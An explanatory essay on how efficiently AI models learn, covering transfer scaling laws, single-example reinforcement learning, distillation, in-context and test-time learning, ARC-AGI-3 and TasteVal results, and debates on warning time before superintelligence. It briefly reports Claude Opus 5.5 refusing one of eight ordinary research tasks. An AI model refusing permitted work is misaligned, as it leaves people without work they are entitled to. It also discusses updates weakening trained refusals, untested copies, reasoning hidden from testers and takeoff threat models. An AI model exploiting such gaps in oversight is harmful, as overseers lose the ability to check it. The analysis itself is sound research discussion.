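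*Empirical evidence against the longest training run* found that the lengths of past training runs were consistent with all of the economic model's upper limits except the shortest, but that the data didn't support the model's account of how researchers choose a length. The model is therefore more useful for setting a rough upper limit on run length than for predicting it.

The ceiling applies to a single run, but a system can keep learning across several. Developers regularly save a model's weights and can resume training later on better chips, sometimes with a better method. Meituan did something like this when it grew LongCat-Flash from a smaller, partly trained model. If general intelligence turned out to need years of serial learning, developers could spread that learning over shorter runs without starting again.

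## Learning a new skill from a pretrained model

Developers can use a model's saved weights to continue an old training run or to teach the model something new. A company that wants a model to draft contracts or fix software starts with one already trained on trillions of tokens. That model can already read and write English and follow an argument across paragraphs, and its training data included many contracts, so it only has to learn what is new.

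### How much data pretraining replaces

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this head start for computer code. They trained some networks on the programming language Python from random weights, and others on ordinary text first and then on Python. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much additional Python a network of the same size would have needed to predict code equally well without the pretraining. They called this amount the effective data transferred, *D*_T, and found that it roughly followed

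*D*_T = *k* · *D*_F^α · *N*^β

where *D*_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and *N* is the number of parameters. For models pretrained on text, *k* was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python. The formula gives

19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 140 million characters

so the pretraining was worth about 470 times as much Python as the model saw. Hernandez and colleagues' measured curves put the figure for this model nearer 1,000, because the formula is a compromise between many models and doesn't fit each one exactly.

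Pretraining gives less of an advantage when the model has more Python to learn from. With 3 million characters of Python, the same model's pretraining would be worth only about 70 times that amount. Pretraining on data closer to Python helps more. If half the pretraining data is code in other languages, the formula estimates that pretraining is worth about 1,800 times the original 300,000 characters of Python.

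Pretraining increased the total amount of experience, because the text collection contained 24 billion characters and replaced only 140 million characters of Python. Pretraining saves experience overall only if the model then uses it to learn many skills.

Pretraining can even do harm. When Python data was plentiful, small pretrained models performed worse than models trained only on Python. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification and compared it to an athlete who takes up a sport late and has to overcome bad habits. Their formula applies only when fine-tuning data is scarce, and they tested it on one target language.

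*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) proposes a later formula for the loss after fine-tuning:

*L* = (*A*/*p*^a + *G*)/*f*^b + *E*

Here *p* is the amount of pretraining data, *f* is the amount of fine-tuning data, and *E* is the loss that no training can remove. *G* is the transfer gap, which remains even with unlimited pretraining. Only fine-tuning on the skill itself reduces its effect, so when *G* is large, pretraining is a poor substitute for fine-tuning.

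### Reasoning from one example

Researchers have found that pretrained models can improve greatly at mathematical reasoning with very little new data. *LIMO: Less is More for Reasoning* (2025) describes fine-tuning with fewer than a thousand examples. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a single problem.

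They trained the model by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program gives each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each attempt then receives a score relative to its group:

(reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight fail, they get the same reward, and the model gets no information about what to do differently.

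Training on one well-chosen problem raised the score of a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single maths problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology.

Training on a single problem can still involve a lot of practice. Wang and colleagues' model attempted its problem 1,024 times in every training step, and the best results came after well over a million attempts.

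The model also seems to have learned little from the problem itself. One of the most effective problems was to calculate how fast the wind must blow to put a certain pressure on a sail. Before training, the model gave the best answer, 12.7, in 58% of its attempts. The answer key said 12.8, so the training rewarded a slightly wrong answer. When Wang and colleagues changed the key to 4, the model still reached 57.0% on MATH500. It reached 63.4% when they trained it only to vary its output, without any reward. Part of the improvement came from fixing the format of its answers, since the untrained model sometimes rambled and never stated a final answer.

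Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested when one example is enough. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Test | Before | One example | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 40.8% | 65.2% | 71.0% |
| KOR-Bench Operation problems | 27.2% | 69.2% | 82.4% |
| KOR-Bench Logic problems | 8.0% | 8.0% | 46.4% |
| SynLogic puzzles | 1.5% | 0.8% | 42.6% |

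Training on one example worked well only where the model could already find correct answers given enough attempts. On the logic puzzles, the model needed the full training set.

The SynLogic result is partly due to the choice of example. The model initially failed every attempt at that puzzle, so it had no successes to learn from. Wu and colleagues then tried two easier puzzles, one that the model solved at first in one of 16 attempts and another that it solved in five of 16. It soon mastered both and got better at other puzzles of the same type, but it didn't improve at other types.

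Some of the maths gains may come from memorised test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 question, Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word 21% of the time. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training with meaningless rewards leads Qwen models to retrieve memorised answers. But memorisation can't explain all the gains, because training on one example also improved results on the Operation problems, and the model couldn't complete any of those questions.

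### Teaching a skill or drawing one out

A model that improves after training may have learned a new skill, or the training may have drawn out a skill that it already had but rarely used. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains that the difference matters for safety because people with few resources may be able to draw out a hidden skill, whereas teaching a new one takes more information. A test of the original model could also give false reassurance about how much learning is left, because it might not distinguish a hidden skill from a missing one.

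Researchers usually try to tell the two apart by giving the original model many more attempts. If its chance of solving a problem is *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises the chance per attempt to 50% makes the model far more useful, but the original model could already find the solution. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that original models often catch up with their trained versions when both get enough attempts. This suggests that the training mostly draws out abilities the model already has.

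Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the specific token choices that training changes. Reinforcement learning raised a small Qwen model's score on 120 hard competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model begin its answer with "Alright" alone recovered 35%.

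The finding shows that the original model could carry out most of the steps, but not that it already knew everything it needed, because the trained model supplied the 4%. A weak chess player who gets a grandmaster's advice on one move in 25 may play much better, but that wouldn't show that the player already knew those moves.

Some gains come from better answer formatting rather than better reasoning. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines models trained by reinforcement learning and then tested on multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Giving answers in a form that the grading software could read accounted for most of the reported gain in models with 7 billion parameters, but almost none of the gain in one model with 32 billion.

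The best evidence for new skills comes from tasks that combine several steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions that need two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Of 100 such questions, the trained model solved five that the original had failed in 64 attempts, and failed one that the original had solved. On maths problems, which weren't part of the training, it solved three that the original had failed and failed the same number that the original had solved.

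The difference between five and one is small and could be due to chance. Also, a model with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt will fail all 64 attempts more than half the time, so the original model may have been able to answer some of the five.

Researchers have more control in experiments with artificial tasks because they know what the model has already learned. Qu describes work by Yuan and colleagues, who taught a model two functions, *f* and *g*, but never showed it *f*(*g*(*x*)). Reinforcement learning then taught it to combine them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a similar result, in which the original model still did not match the trained one after hundreds of attempts. When the original model lacked the component skills, it caught up within 32 attempts, so the training had only amplified what it could already do. *New Skills or Sharper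 Primitives?* (2026) also concludes that reinforcement learning can create new abilities by improving the simpler steps that make them up.

Qu argues that the answer depends on the model's state before training, and proposes measuring how often the model already produces complete solutions and how well it performs each component skill separately.

- If it sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning can make them more frequent.
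- If it has the component skills but almost never combines them, it may learn to combine them, but only if it occasionally succeeds during training.
- If it lacks the component skills, it probably needs to learn them from examples first.

In Qu's own experiments, small models that had mastered every component still failed to learn the combination if they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples of the combination was enough for them to start learning it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly describes how a teacher's help on a few problems just beyond a model's ability let the model continue through reinforcement learning. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) therefore credits such new abilities to the whole system of rewards, search and new information,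 rather than to rewards alone.

Two other tests don't depend on counting successes. Donoway and colleagues measure how much information a model absorbs from its fine-tuning data. For each example, they take the model's loss before it trains on that example, subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples, and add up the differences. Suppose the loss falls steadily from 1 bit to 0.2 bits. If this takes 1,000 examples, the total is about 400 bits, which suggests that fine-tuning taught the model the skill. If it takes ten examples, the total is only about 4 bits, so the model probably had the skill already.

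*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes training only a random fraction of a model's weights. If the model learns a behaviour this way much more easily than similar models believed to lack it, the behaviour was probably already present.

### Hundreds of experts for each skill

Comparisons of people with untrained networks are unfair because people start with years of relevant experience. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published in June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel tries to avoid this objection by looking at what models need to learn a new skill after pretraining. An educated person can learn a new programming language without 100 different teachers, but Patel argues that a pretrained model needs at least hundreds of human experts for each added skill. These experts write sample answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking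 schemes.

As evidence, Patel points to the industry that supplies this work, which earns billions of dollars a year. Companies such as Mercor and Surge advertise for lawyers to write realistic securities filings and for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. A model may also need hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

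This fits the finding that a model can't learn by reinforcement from problems it never solves. Experts' examples give it a first chance of success, and practice then makes it succeed more often.

But companies may buy more than models need. Pretrained models can often adapt quickly because they already represent the relevant ideas. A model that knows many programming languages can often use an unfamiliar software tool after reading its manual once. This learning happens within a single task and may not need any change to the model's weights. The four Gemini 4 Argon agents that killed Minecraft's Ender Dragon in October 2026 also relied on knowledge from text instead of months of practice.

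Developers have also had little reason to economise. If a model will serve millions of customers, hiring another hundred experts costs little compared with the extra revenue from a more reliable product. Customers also expect the model to handle unusual cases that a new employee would take to a supervisor.

Companies could measure how much of the data they need. Hernandez and colleagues suggested fine-tuning a model on 1% and then 10% of a dataset before deciding whether to collect more. If a model learned nearly the same skill from 1% of the experts' examples, companies would mostly be paying Patel's hundreds of experts for extra reliability. If it needed nearly all the examples to learn the skill, Patel's objection would be much stronger.

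### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a new model, called the student, learns from the outputs of an older one, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher answers many questions and the developer fine-tunes the student on the answers. If the developer can also see the teacher's probabilities for each next token, the student can learn to match them by minimising

−Σ *q*(*v*) · log *p*(*v*)

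where the sum runs over every possible token *v*, *q* is the teacher's probability and *p* is the student's. This gives the student more information than ordinary text does. A sentence that ends in "sofa" shows only that "sofa" came next, while the teacher's probabilities might show that "couch" would have been almost as likely.

Distillation saves time because finding a good answer is often much harder than learning from it. Suppose the first model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. Its developer needs about 1,000 attempts to find one solution, but a second developer distilling the model can train on that solution immediately. The second developer also benefits from the work of the experts who taught the first model, without hiring them.

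A small model that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 reasoning model illustrates the size of the effect. Before training it further, Wang and colleagues found that it averaged 37.4% on six sets of maths problems, compared with 17.6% for the Qwen maths model of the same size. The Qwen model's formatting problems probably explain some of the difference.

Epoch AI estimates that models with freely available weights are only about four months behind the best closed ones, and Patel thinks distillation is the reason. Anyone who pays for access to a leading model can collect its answers, but can't learn its design or training details from them. Patel argues that if the design and training details mattered most, followers would find it harder to catch up. The argument is suggestive, but followers also read published research, hire experienced staff and buy their own expert data.

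A follower's short training time is therefore poor evidence about how long the first model needed. Distillation also has limits. The student learns only about the questions its developer asks the teacher, and a small student may not be able to reproduce everything a large teacher can do. Copying answers doesn't by itself show how to solve problems the teacher can't, so the developer at the frontier still has to find new solutions.

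### One training, a million copies

People have to learn a job one at a time, but a developer can copy a trained model. Suppose a job takes 2,000 hours of training, or about a year of full-time work, and a million people do it. Together they spend

2,000 × 1,000,000 = 2 billion hours

on training. A model that needs 100 times as much experience as one person uses

100 × 2,000 = 200,000 hours

and then every copy has the skill. The model is 100 times less efficient than each worker, but the total is 10,000 times smaller. If all 200,000 hours had to come from people demonstrating the job, 100 people could supply them in a year.

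Patel accepts this point. Someone who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer would never finish, but a model can read it and then use what it learned in billions of sessions.

The advantage depends on how many people need the same skill. In this example, the model uses fewer hours only if more than 100 workers would otherwise need the training. If only 30 people do a job, they need 60,000 hours in total, and the model would need more than three times as many. Jobs that depend on one company's customers, machines or unwritten rules could also fall below the threshold, even if they have common titles such as "accountant". If a job changes so much that everyone has to retrain each year, the model also needs another 200,000 hours each year. Whether collecting data for every job would slow AI progress depends partly on how many jobs are similar enough to share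 the same training.

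## Learning after training, while doing the task

A new accountant learns about a company's customers and unwritten rules by working there. Developers can't train a model on all of these in advance, so a model that did the job well would also have to learn them at work. A trained model can learn from text in its context (the input it can use to produce the next token), from notes it stores and rereads, or by updating its weights during use.

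| Way of learning | What changes | How long it lasts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Only the text the model is working with | Until the text leaves the context | Each new token must be compared with all the earlier ones |
| Notes and other stored memory | Files outside the model | Until someone deletes them | Writing, finding and rereading them, and losing whatever the model didn't write down |
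| Weight updates | The model itself | As long as someone keeps the new weights | More computation, a separate set of weights for each user, and possible damage to old skills |

### Learning a language from a book

Most language models use context through a mechanism called attention. For each token *i* in its context, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ. For the token it is working on, it computes a query *q* and then takes in the weighted sum

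Σ *a*ᵢ · *v*ᵢ, with *a*ᵢ proportional to e^(*q*·*k*ᵢ)

so the tokens whose keys best match the query count most. If the context contains a dictionary entry for a foreign word, the query from that word in a later sentence can match the entry and bring in its meaning. The model's weights stay the same, so it no longer knows the word once the entry leaves its context.

Reading *T* tokens this way takes about *T*²/2 comparisons. A context ten times as long therefore needs 100 times as many.

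Researchers test this kind of learning with Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia that hardly appears on the web. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the model gets a grammar book, a word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations. One version of the test uses only the grammar book's most important chapters, about 100,000 tokens, which a person could read in five hours.

The model may use the book differently from a linguist. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) examines individual translations and describes a case where the book's translated example sentences did more than its explanations to help the model get the grammar right. If that case is typical, the model learns more by matching examples than by applying rules it has read.

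*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from August 2025, raises the more general possibility that examples in context only help a model recall ideas from its training. Kalamang vocabulary is an exception, since a model is very unlikely to have learned it from the web, but the model was trained on many other languages with nouns, verbs and possessives.

The essay's main evidence was that models couldn't solve the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the player sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. That evidence is out of date. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 as scoring 98.5% on the first set of puzzles and 95.8% on the harder second set.

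The high scores don't fully remove the doubt, because developers may have trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the third test in the series, reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' usual code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) even though the prompt didn't mention the code or the name of the test.

### Games without instructions

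ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 new games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the controls or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar objects such as keys, so that players must rely on very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and things fall.

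The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If people typically finish a level in *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI scores

(*h*/*a*)²

for that level, up to a cap slightly above the human standard. An AI that takes twice as many actions as people therefore gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action.

To set the human standard, the organisers paid 458 members of the public to play in a test centre in San Francisco, with one attempt at each game. They published 342 of these attempts, all on the 25 easiest games, alongside ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Players finished the game in 145 of them, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of the 14 who tried another did.

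The scoring now uses the median number of actions among people who completed each level. A typical person would score below 100%, because the median leaves out people who got stuck.

| Model | Month (2026) | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its own notes | September | 62.7% |
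| GPT-6 Astra, keeping its reasoning | September | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100.00% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a run in which GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6%. The model used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The organisers had expected that models able to solve the games would still need many more actions than people.

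The best models can therefore learn a small, unfamiliar game from no more experience than a person needs, but they are much more expensive. The run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, while the organisers paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus a bonus for each game they finished.

The cause of such a rapid improvement is less clear. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that targeted training may explain Opus 5's jump in July. Practice on similar games would give a model a much better prior for ARC-AGI-3, though the model would still have to work out each new game's rules. Giving the same models a very different kind of unfamiliar task would test this explanation.

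The low scores in March may also have understated how well models could learn. *DiG-bench* (2026) presented text versions of five of the public games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.40% on the official test, cleared every level of these versions, and people's advantage in the number of actions disappeared. The text games were not exact copies, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, but the result suggests that the model's main problem was with the grids rather than with learning rules.

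### The value of a good memory

GPT-6 Astra's two scores in September came from the same model with different memory. In the standard test, the model kept only the notes it chose to write. In the other, it also kept its earlier reasoning, and the software shortened long conversations to fit in the context. The difference was largest when the model had little time to think. At the "low" reasoning setting, it scored 17.5% with only its notes and 98.0% with the fuller memory.

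The second arrangement is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. It was also more than three times as fast and used about half as many tokens on the games that the model solved under both arrangements.

ARC Prize's main list puts GPT-6 at 99.95%, so that score seems to come from the arrangement with better memory, and the November scores probably do too. The scores up to July presumably come from the standard test. If so, better memory accounts for part of the rise from 30% to 100%, and the rise from 30% to 62.7% is the fairest measure of how much the models themselves improved.

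GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for its notes on each game, which recorded where things were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In a separate test where it could also write programs, it built up a set of tools as it played. In a maze game, it started with a pathfinding program, added one for combat when guards appeared, and then wrote a third to predict the guards' patrols. A later player, human or machine, could use those programs without having played the game.

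### Updating the weights while reading

People remember the gist of a long book without keeping every sentence in mind. Test-time training tries to do something similar by storing what a model reads in its weights. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, describe a model that treats the text in front of it as more training data:

1. It reads about a thousand tokens and predicts each one before seeing it.
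2. It calculates how to change some of its weights so that its predictions would have been better.
3. It makes that change and reads the next thousand tokens with the new weights.

This is the same update rule developers use in pretraining. A text of 128,000 tokens leads to about 128 serial updates, each starting from the weights the last one produced. Larger batches would need fewer updates, but Tandon and colleagues found that larger batches made the predictions significantly worse.

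Running this procedure on an ordinary pretrained model helps only slightly, because ordinary pretraining optimizes the weights to predict well as they are, not after test-time training has changed them. Tandon and colleagues therefore trained the model by having it update its weights as it read each text, measuring its average loss, and adjusting the starting weights to reduce that loss.

The model also keeps an exact record of the last 8,000 tokens, which it reads with ordinary attention. The researchers updated only the last quarter of its layers, because updating more took more computation and improved the predictions only slightly. To protect what the model learned in pretraining, they gave each updated layer a second set of weights that never changes.

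The largest model had 3 billion parameters. It predicted long books slightly better than a model with attention over the whole text, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast. The time it needs for each token doesn't depend on how much it has already read.

But the model was very bad at remembering details. The researchers hid a pass-key, a number or a long random code in a text and asked the model to find it.

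| Hidden item, in 128,000 tokens | Full attention | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-key | 99% | 6% |
| Number | 86% | 5% |
| Random code | 64% | 3% |

A worker needs to remember both how things work and exact details. An accountant who understands a client's business but can't remember any invoice numbers has to look them up. A model with test-time training would need notes or a search tool for the same reason. Its learning is also temporary, because the model goes back to its starting weights for each new text.

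### Learning from experiments

Research can take days, much longer than the minutes needed to work out a game's rules. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) compared how efficiently models and human experts learn from their own experiments. They created eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The person or model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI model, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and 120 hours of calendar time.

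The main measure is how much computing the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by how much the model needed. If the expert used 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reached with 20, the model was twice as efficient. This is close to sample efficiency if experiments are counted as the experience.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt at each task. The model was 2.3 times as efficient (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its cost per attempt was about a thirtieth of the experts' average. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of computing to match what the expert achieved in 40 hours.

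The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, relative to the experts', have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models have therefore improved mainly in how quickly they reach good results.

Each expert spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the subject before starting, but couldn't use AI to design experiments. The models had learned about the field in pretraining and had no limit on thinking time within the 120 hours. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changed the result.

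Jaffe and Sherburn point out that the tasks were easy to check and gave quick feedback. A model can run many experiments in 40 hours if each one is short. The result is much weaker evidence about work where it takes months to learn a single useful lesson.

### From the first hour to the first year

*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* states the main doubt about learning in use: "Everything that current models do, they do in their first hour on the job." A new employee also has to look everything up on the first day, but less and less after that. TasteVal shows that this description of models is now too pessimistic about the first few days, though it could still be right about the first year.

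Context length is one limit on this kind of learning. At Dwarkesh Patel's figure of 2,000 words an hour, a context of a million tokens holds about 375 hours of experience, or nine working weeks. A full working year would take about 5.3 million tokens and require 28 times as many comparisons between tokens. Notes and shortened conversations get around this limit, but they leave things out.

A model can also fail to find details that are still in its context. Tandon and colleagues' model with full attention found the hidden number 99% of the time in 8,000 tokens but only 86% of the time in 128,000. A design that needs less computation, because it uses full attention in only one layer out of six, fell from 100% to 21% on the pass-key test. These were small models, and leading ones probably do better, but developers of any long-context model have to balance computation against recall.

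Dividing a long project among several agents keeps each context short, but it can waste what they learn. A programmer who finishes one part of a large project usually understands the rest better, and many small insights may together show that the whole plan is wrong. An agent that stops running after it writes its part passes on the code but not the insights, unless it wrote them down.

Weight updates could store this kind of understanding, but they can also damage old skills. A small update changes the loss on an old task by approximately

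−η · (*g*_old · *g*_new)

where η is the size of the step, and *g*_old and *g*_new are the gradients of the old and new tasks. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the new task also improves the old skill. If they point in opposite directions, the product is negative and the old skill gets worse. Nothing in the update rule prevents this, because the model isn't practising the old task at the time. Developers can mix old examples into the new training or, like Tandon and colleagues, keep some weights fixed. Mixing in old examples costs more computation, and fixing weights leaves less room for new knowledge.

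Updating weights on real work also raises a privacy problem. A model that has spent a year as an accountant will have learned about its clients as well as about accounting. A developer would have to separate the general skill from the confidential details before merging that learning into a model for everyone. According to the essay, a model trained as an accountant and another trained as a therapist also probably wouldn't merge well, because their weights would have diverged.

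According to the essay, ChatGPT had a form of memory in August 2025, but the model behind it could not change after release. The features OpenAI supplied for GPT-6 Astra a year later, which keep its reasoning and shorten long conversations, also change its context but not its weights. Byrnes lists continual learning as one way brains differ from even a huge language model, and the LessWrong essay he was replying to agrees that a few ideas about learning during use are still missing. But the ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much a model can gain from better memory without those ideas.

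### Tests at release

Developers usually test what a model can do before releasing it. Apart from any skills it missed, the test remains a fair guide if the model can't learn after release, but if the model learns in use, the test shows only what it could do at release.

Suppose two systems both complete 20% of a set of tasks on the day of release. One never improves, and the other gains five percentage points a week. After twelve weeks, the first still completes 20% and the second completes 80%, a difference that a test on release day would not have shown.

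People outside the company can also improve a model without changing its weights. In the tests for *ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself on a version of one game and 97.1% with software that researchers had designed around a few of the public games. The gain was narrow, since the model still scored 0% on another game with the same software. In July 2026, a more general system called Tycho completed all the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* describes Tycho as keeping one growing conversation per game, building a model of the rules, and testing that model before relying on it.

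A better release test would measure how fast a system improves as well as how good it is. Testers could give it a long series of related but unfamiliar tasks, let it keep its memory, and plot its results. ARC-AGI-3 does this over the levels of a single game. Testing what a system will have learned after a year in a job is much harder. The test must either last a year or fit a year's experience into less time, which isn't possible if that experience depends on waiting for customers to reply.

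Running many copies makes the problem worse, because a developer tests one model and may then run a million copies, each of which learns from different work. If the copies share notes, a skill that one of them learns could be available to all of them the next day. If they update their weights, each becomes a slightly different model that nobody has tested, and an update could weaken a trained refusal just as it can weaken an old skill.

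People can follow what a system learns more easily when it stores the learning in notes, at least if the shorthand isn't too dense, than when it stores it in weights, which are hard to read. The arrangement that raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9% preserved reasoning that the test's organisers couldn't see.

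## Warning time if a new learning algorithm is found

Language models attracted users long before they could match experts, so the public has been able to follow their progress through products and tests. A system that learned more like a brain might give people much less to follow. It would start with no knowledge and could not rely on imitating text, so it could look like a failed experiment until shortly before it surpassed people.

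Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that a small group with little equipment is likely to develop artificial superintelligence (ASI) before the world has prepared for it. ASI is AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in almost every field.

### Byrnes's case for little warning

The argument has four steps:

1. A learning algorithm far more powerful than the ones behind language models exists, and researchers will eventually find it.
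2. It needs very little computation.
3. It doesn't get its early abilities by imitating human text, so it does nothing impressive until it can work things out for itself.
4. By then it has almost everything it needs to surpass people.

Byrnes cites the brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists. He thinks the cortex runs roughly the same learning algorithm throughout, in about 100 million repeating units. With this one design, and no further changes to it, people invented farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program that can do what a cortex does. Byrnes concludes that important ideas about learning remain undiscovered. He doesn't expect language models ever to become what he calls AGI, which could, for example, found a company and grow it to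 $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

One objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm and become rich. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but he points to simple inventions that people could have made much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases, and to the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory that was still unsolved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize. Another objection is that language models will find the missing algorithm themselves, as part of a gradual process in which AI improves AI. Byrnes expects language models to be no more than a useful research tool.

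Byrnes guesses that the new algorithm could reach human level with a thousandth of the computation developers used to train language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth of that would be about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

Byrnes guesses that getting from "seemingly irrelevant" to ASI would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He reads the *AI 2027* scenario, in which language models lead to ASI, as involving millions of person-years between the same two points. In calendar time, he guesses 0 to 2 years for his own scenario. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. At the low end, a single training run passes both points, perhaps within the same week.

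These figures end at ASI, so the time until AGI would be shorter. They don't depend on the AI improving itself, although Byrnes thinks self-improvement could speed up the last part. The figures don't cover when the two years would begin, but in 2025 Byrnes put the arrival of the new algorithm "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

### Why usefulness might come late

Much of the argument depends on the third step. A language model that has seen people say something in a certain context will tend to say it in that context too, whether or not it understands why. This imitation gives it useful abilities early. A person who hears something baffling is more likely to ask "huh?" than to repeat it. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to learn from people as a person does, and to work its way up to human understanding from nothing, as AlphaZero did in chess.

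He then argues that any obstacle that could stop such a system from reaching ASI would also stop it from using language or doing useful intellectual work. Once researchers have removed those obstacles, they can give the system more neurons, run it faster, make it more curious, or copy it and merge what the copies learn.

Investors and journalists will also take little notice of the new algorithm until it does something that language models can't. That is much harder now than when Byrnes wrote. A system that reasoned like a bright teenager would have astonished people in 2015, but today most people would probably consider it worse than the chatbots they already have.

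Byrnes also doesn't expect early versions to reach customers. A project that needs few chips doesn't need revenue to pay for them, and its engineers would do better to improve the system than to turn it into a product. He compares the likely state of the field shortly before ASI to that of probabilistic programming, a branch of AI that has keen supporters and a few niche uses but that most people ignore.

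### Would weaker versions come first?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes the general case for more warning in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that this system would already transform the economy and military power.

Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which people would notice. But he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

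Byrnes lists speed, size and copying as reasons why an AGI would soon outperform people. Christiano's reasoning suggests that developers would use these advantages before they reached AGI, to make up for what their systems still lacked. A thousand fast copies of an AI that was only a mediocre researcher might do valuable work years before a single AI could match a good researcher.

Byrnes answers that gradual progress would require an obstacle that lets the system do impressive things but keeps it short of ASI through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. If researchers did get stuck, he adds, they could look for missing tricks in the roughly 100,000 papers that neuroscientists have written about the brain.

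Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offered a candidate in a reply beneath the post. He is the commenter mentioned earlier who expects early versions to be perhaps 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. He thinks closing this gap would take time, and developers would need large clusters until then. He therefore expects somebody to automate much of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train an ASI on a gaming card. He puts the whole transition at roughly six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade.

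Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new algorithm with language models or train it on human text. A brain-like system might do better if it could imitate human text, even if brains don't learn that way. That would make the system useful earlier, and progress would speed up from its existing trend instead of jumping suddenly.

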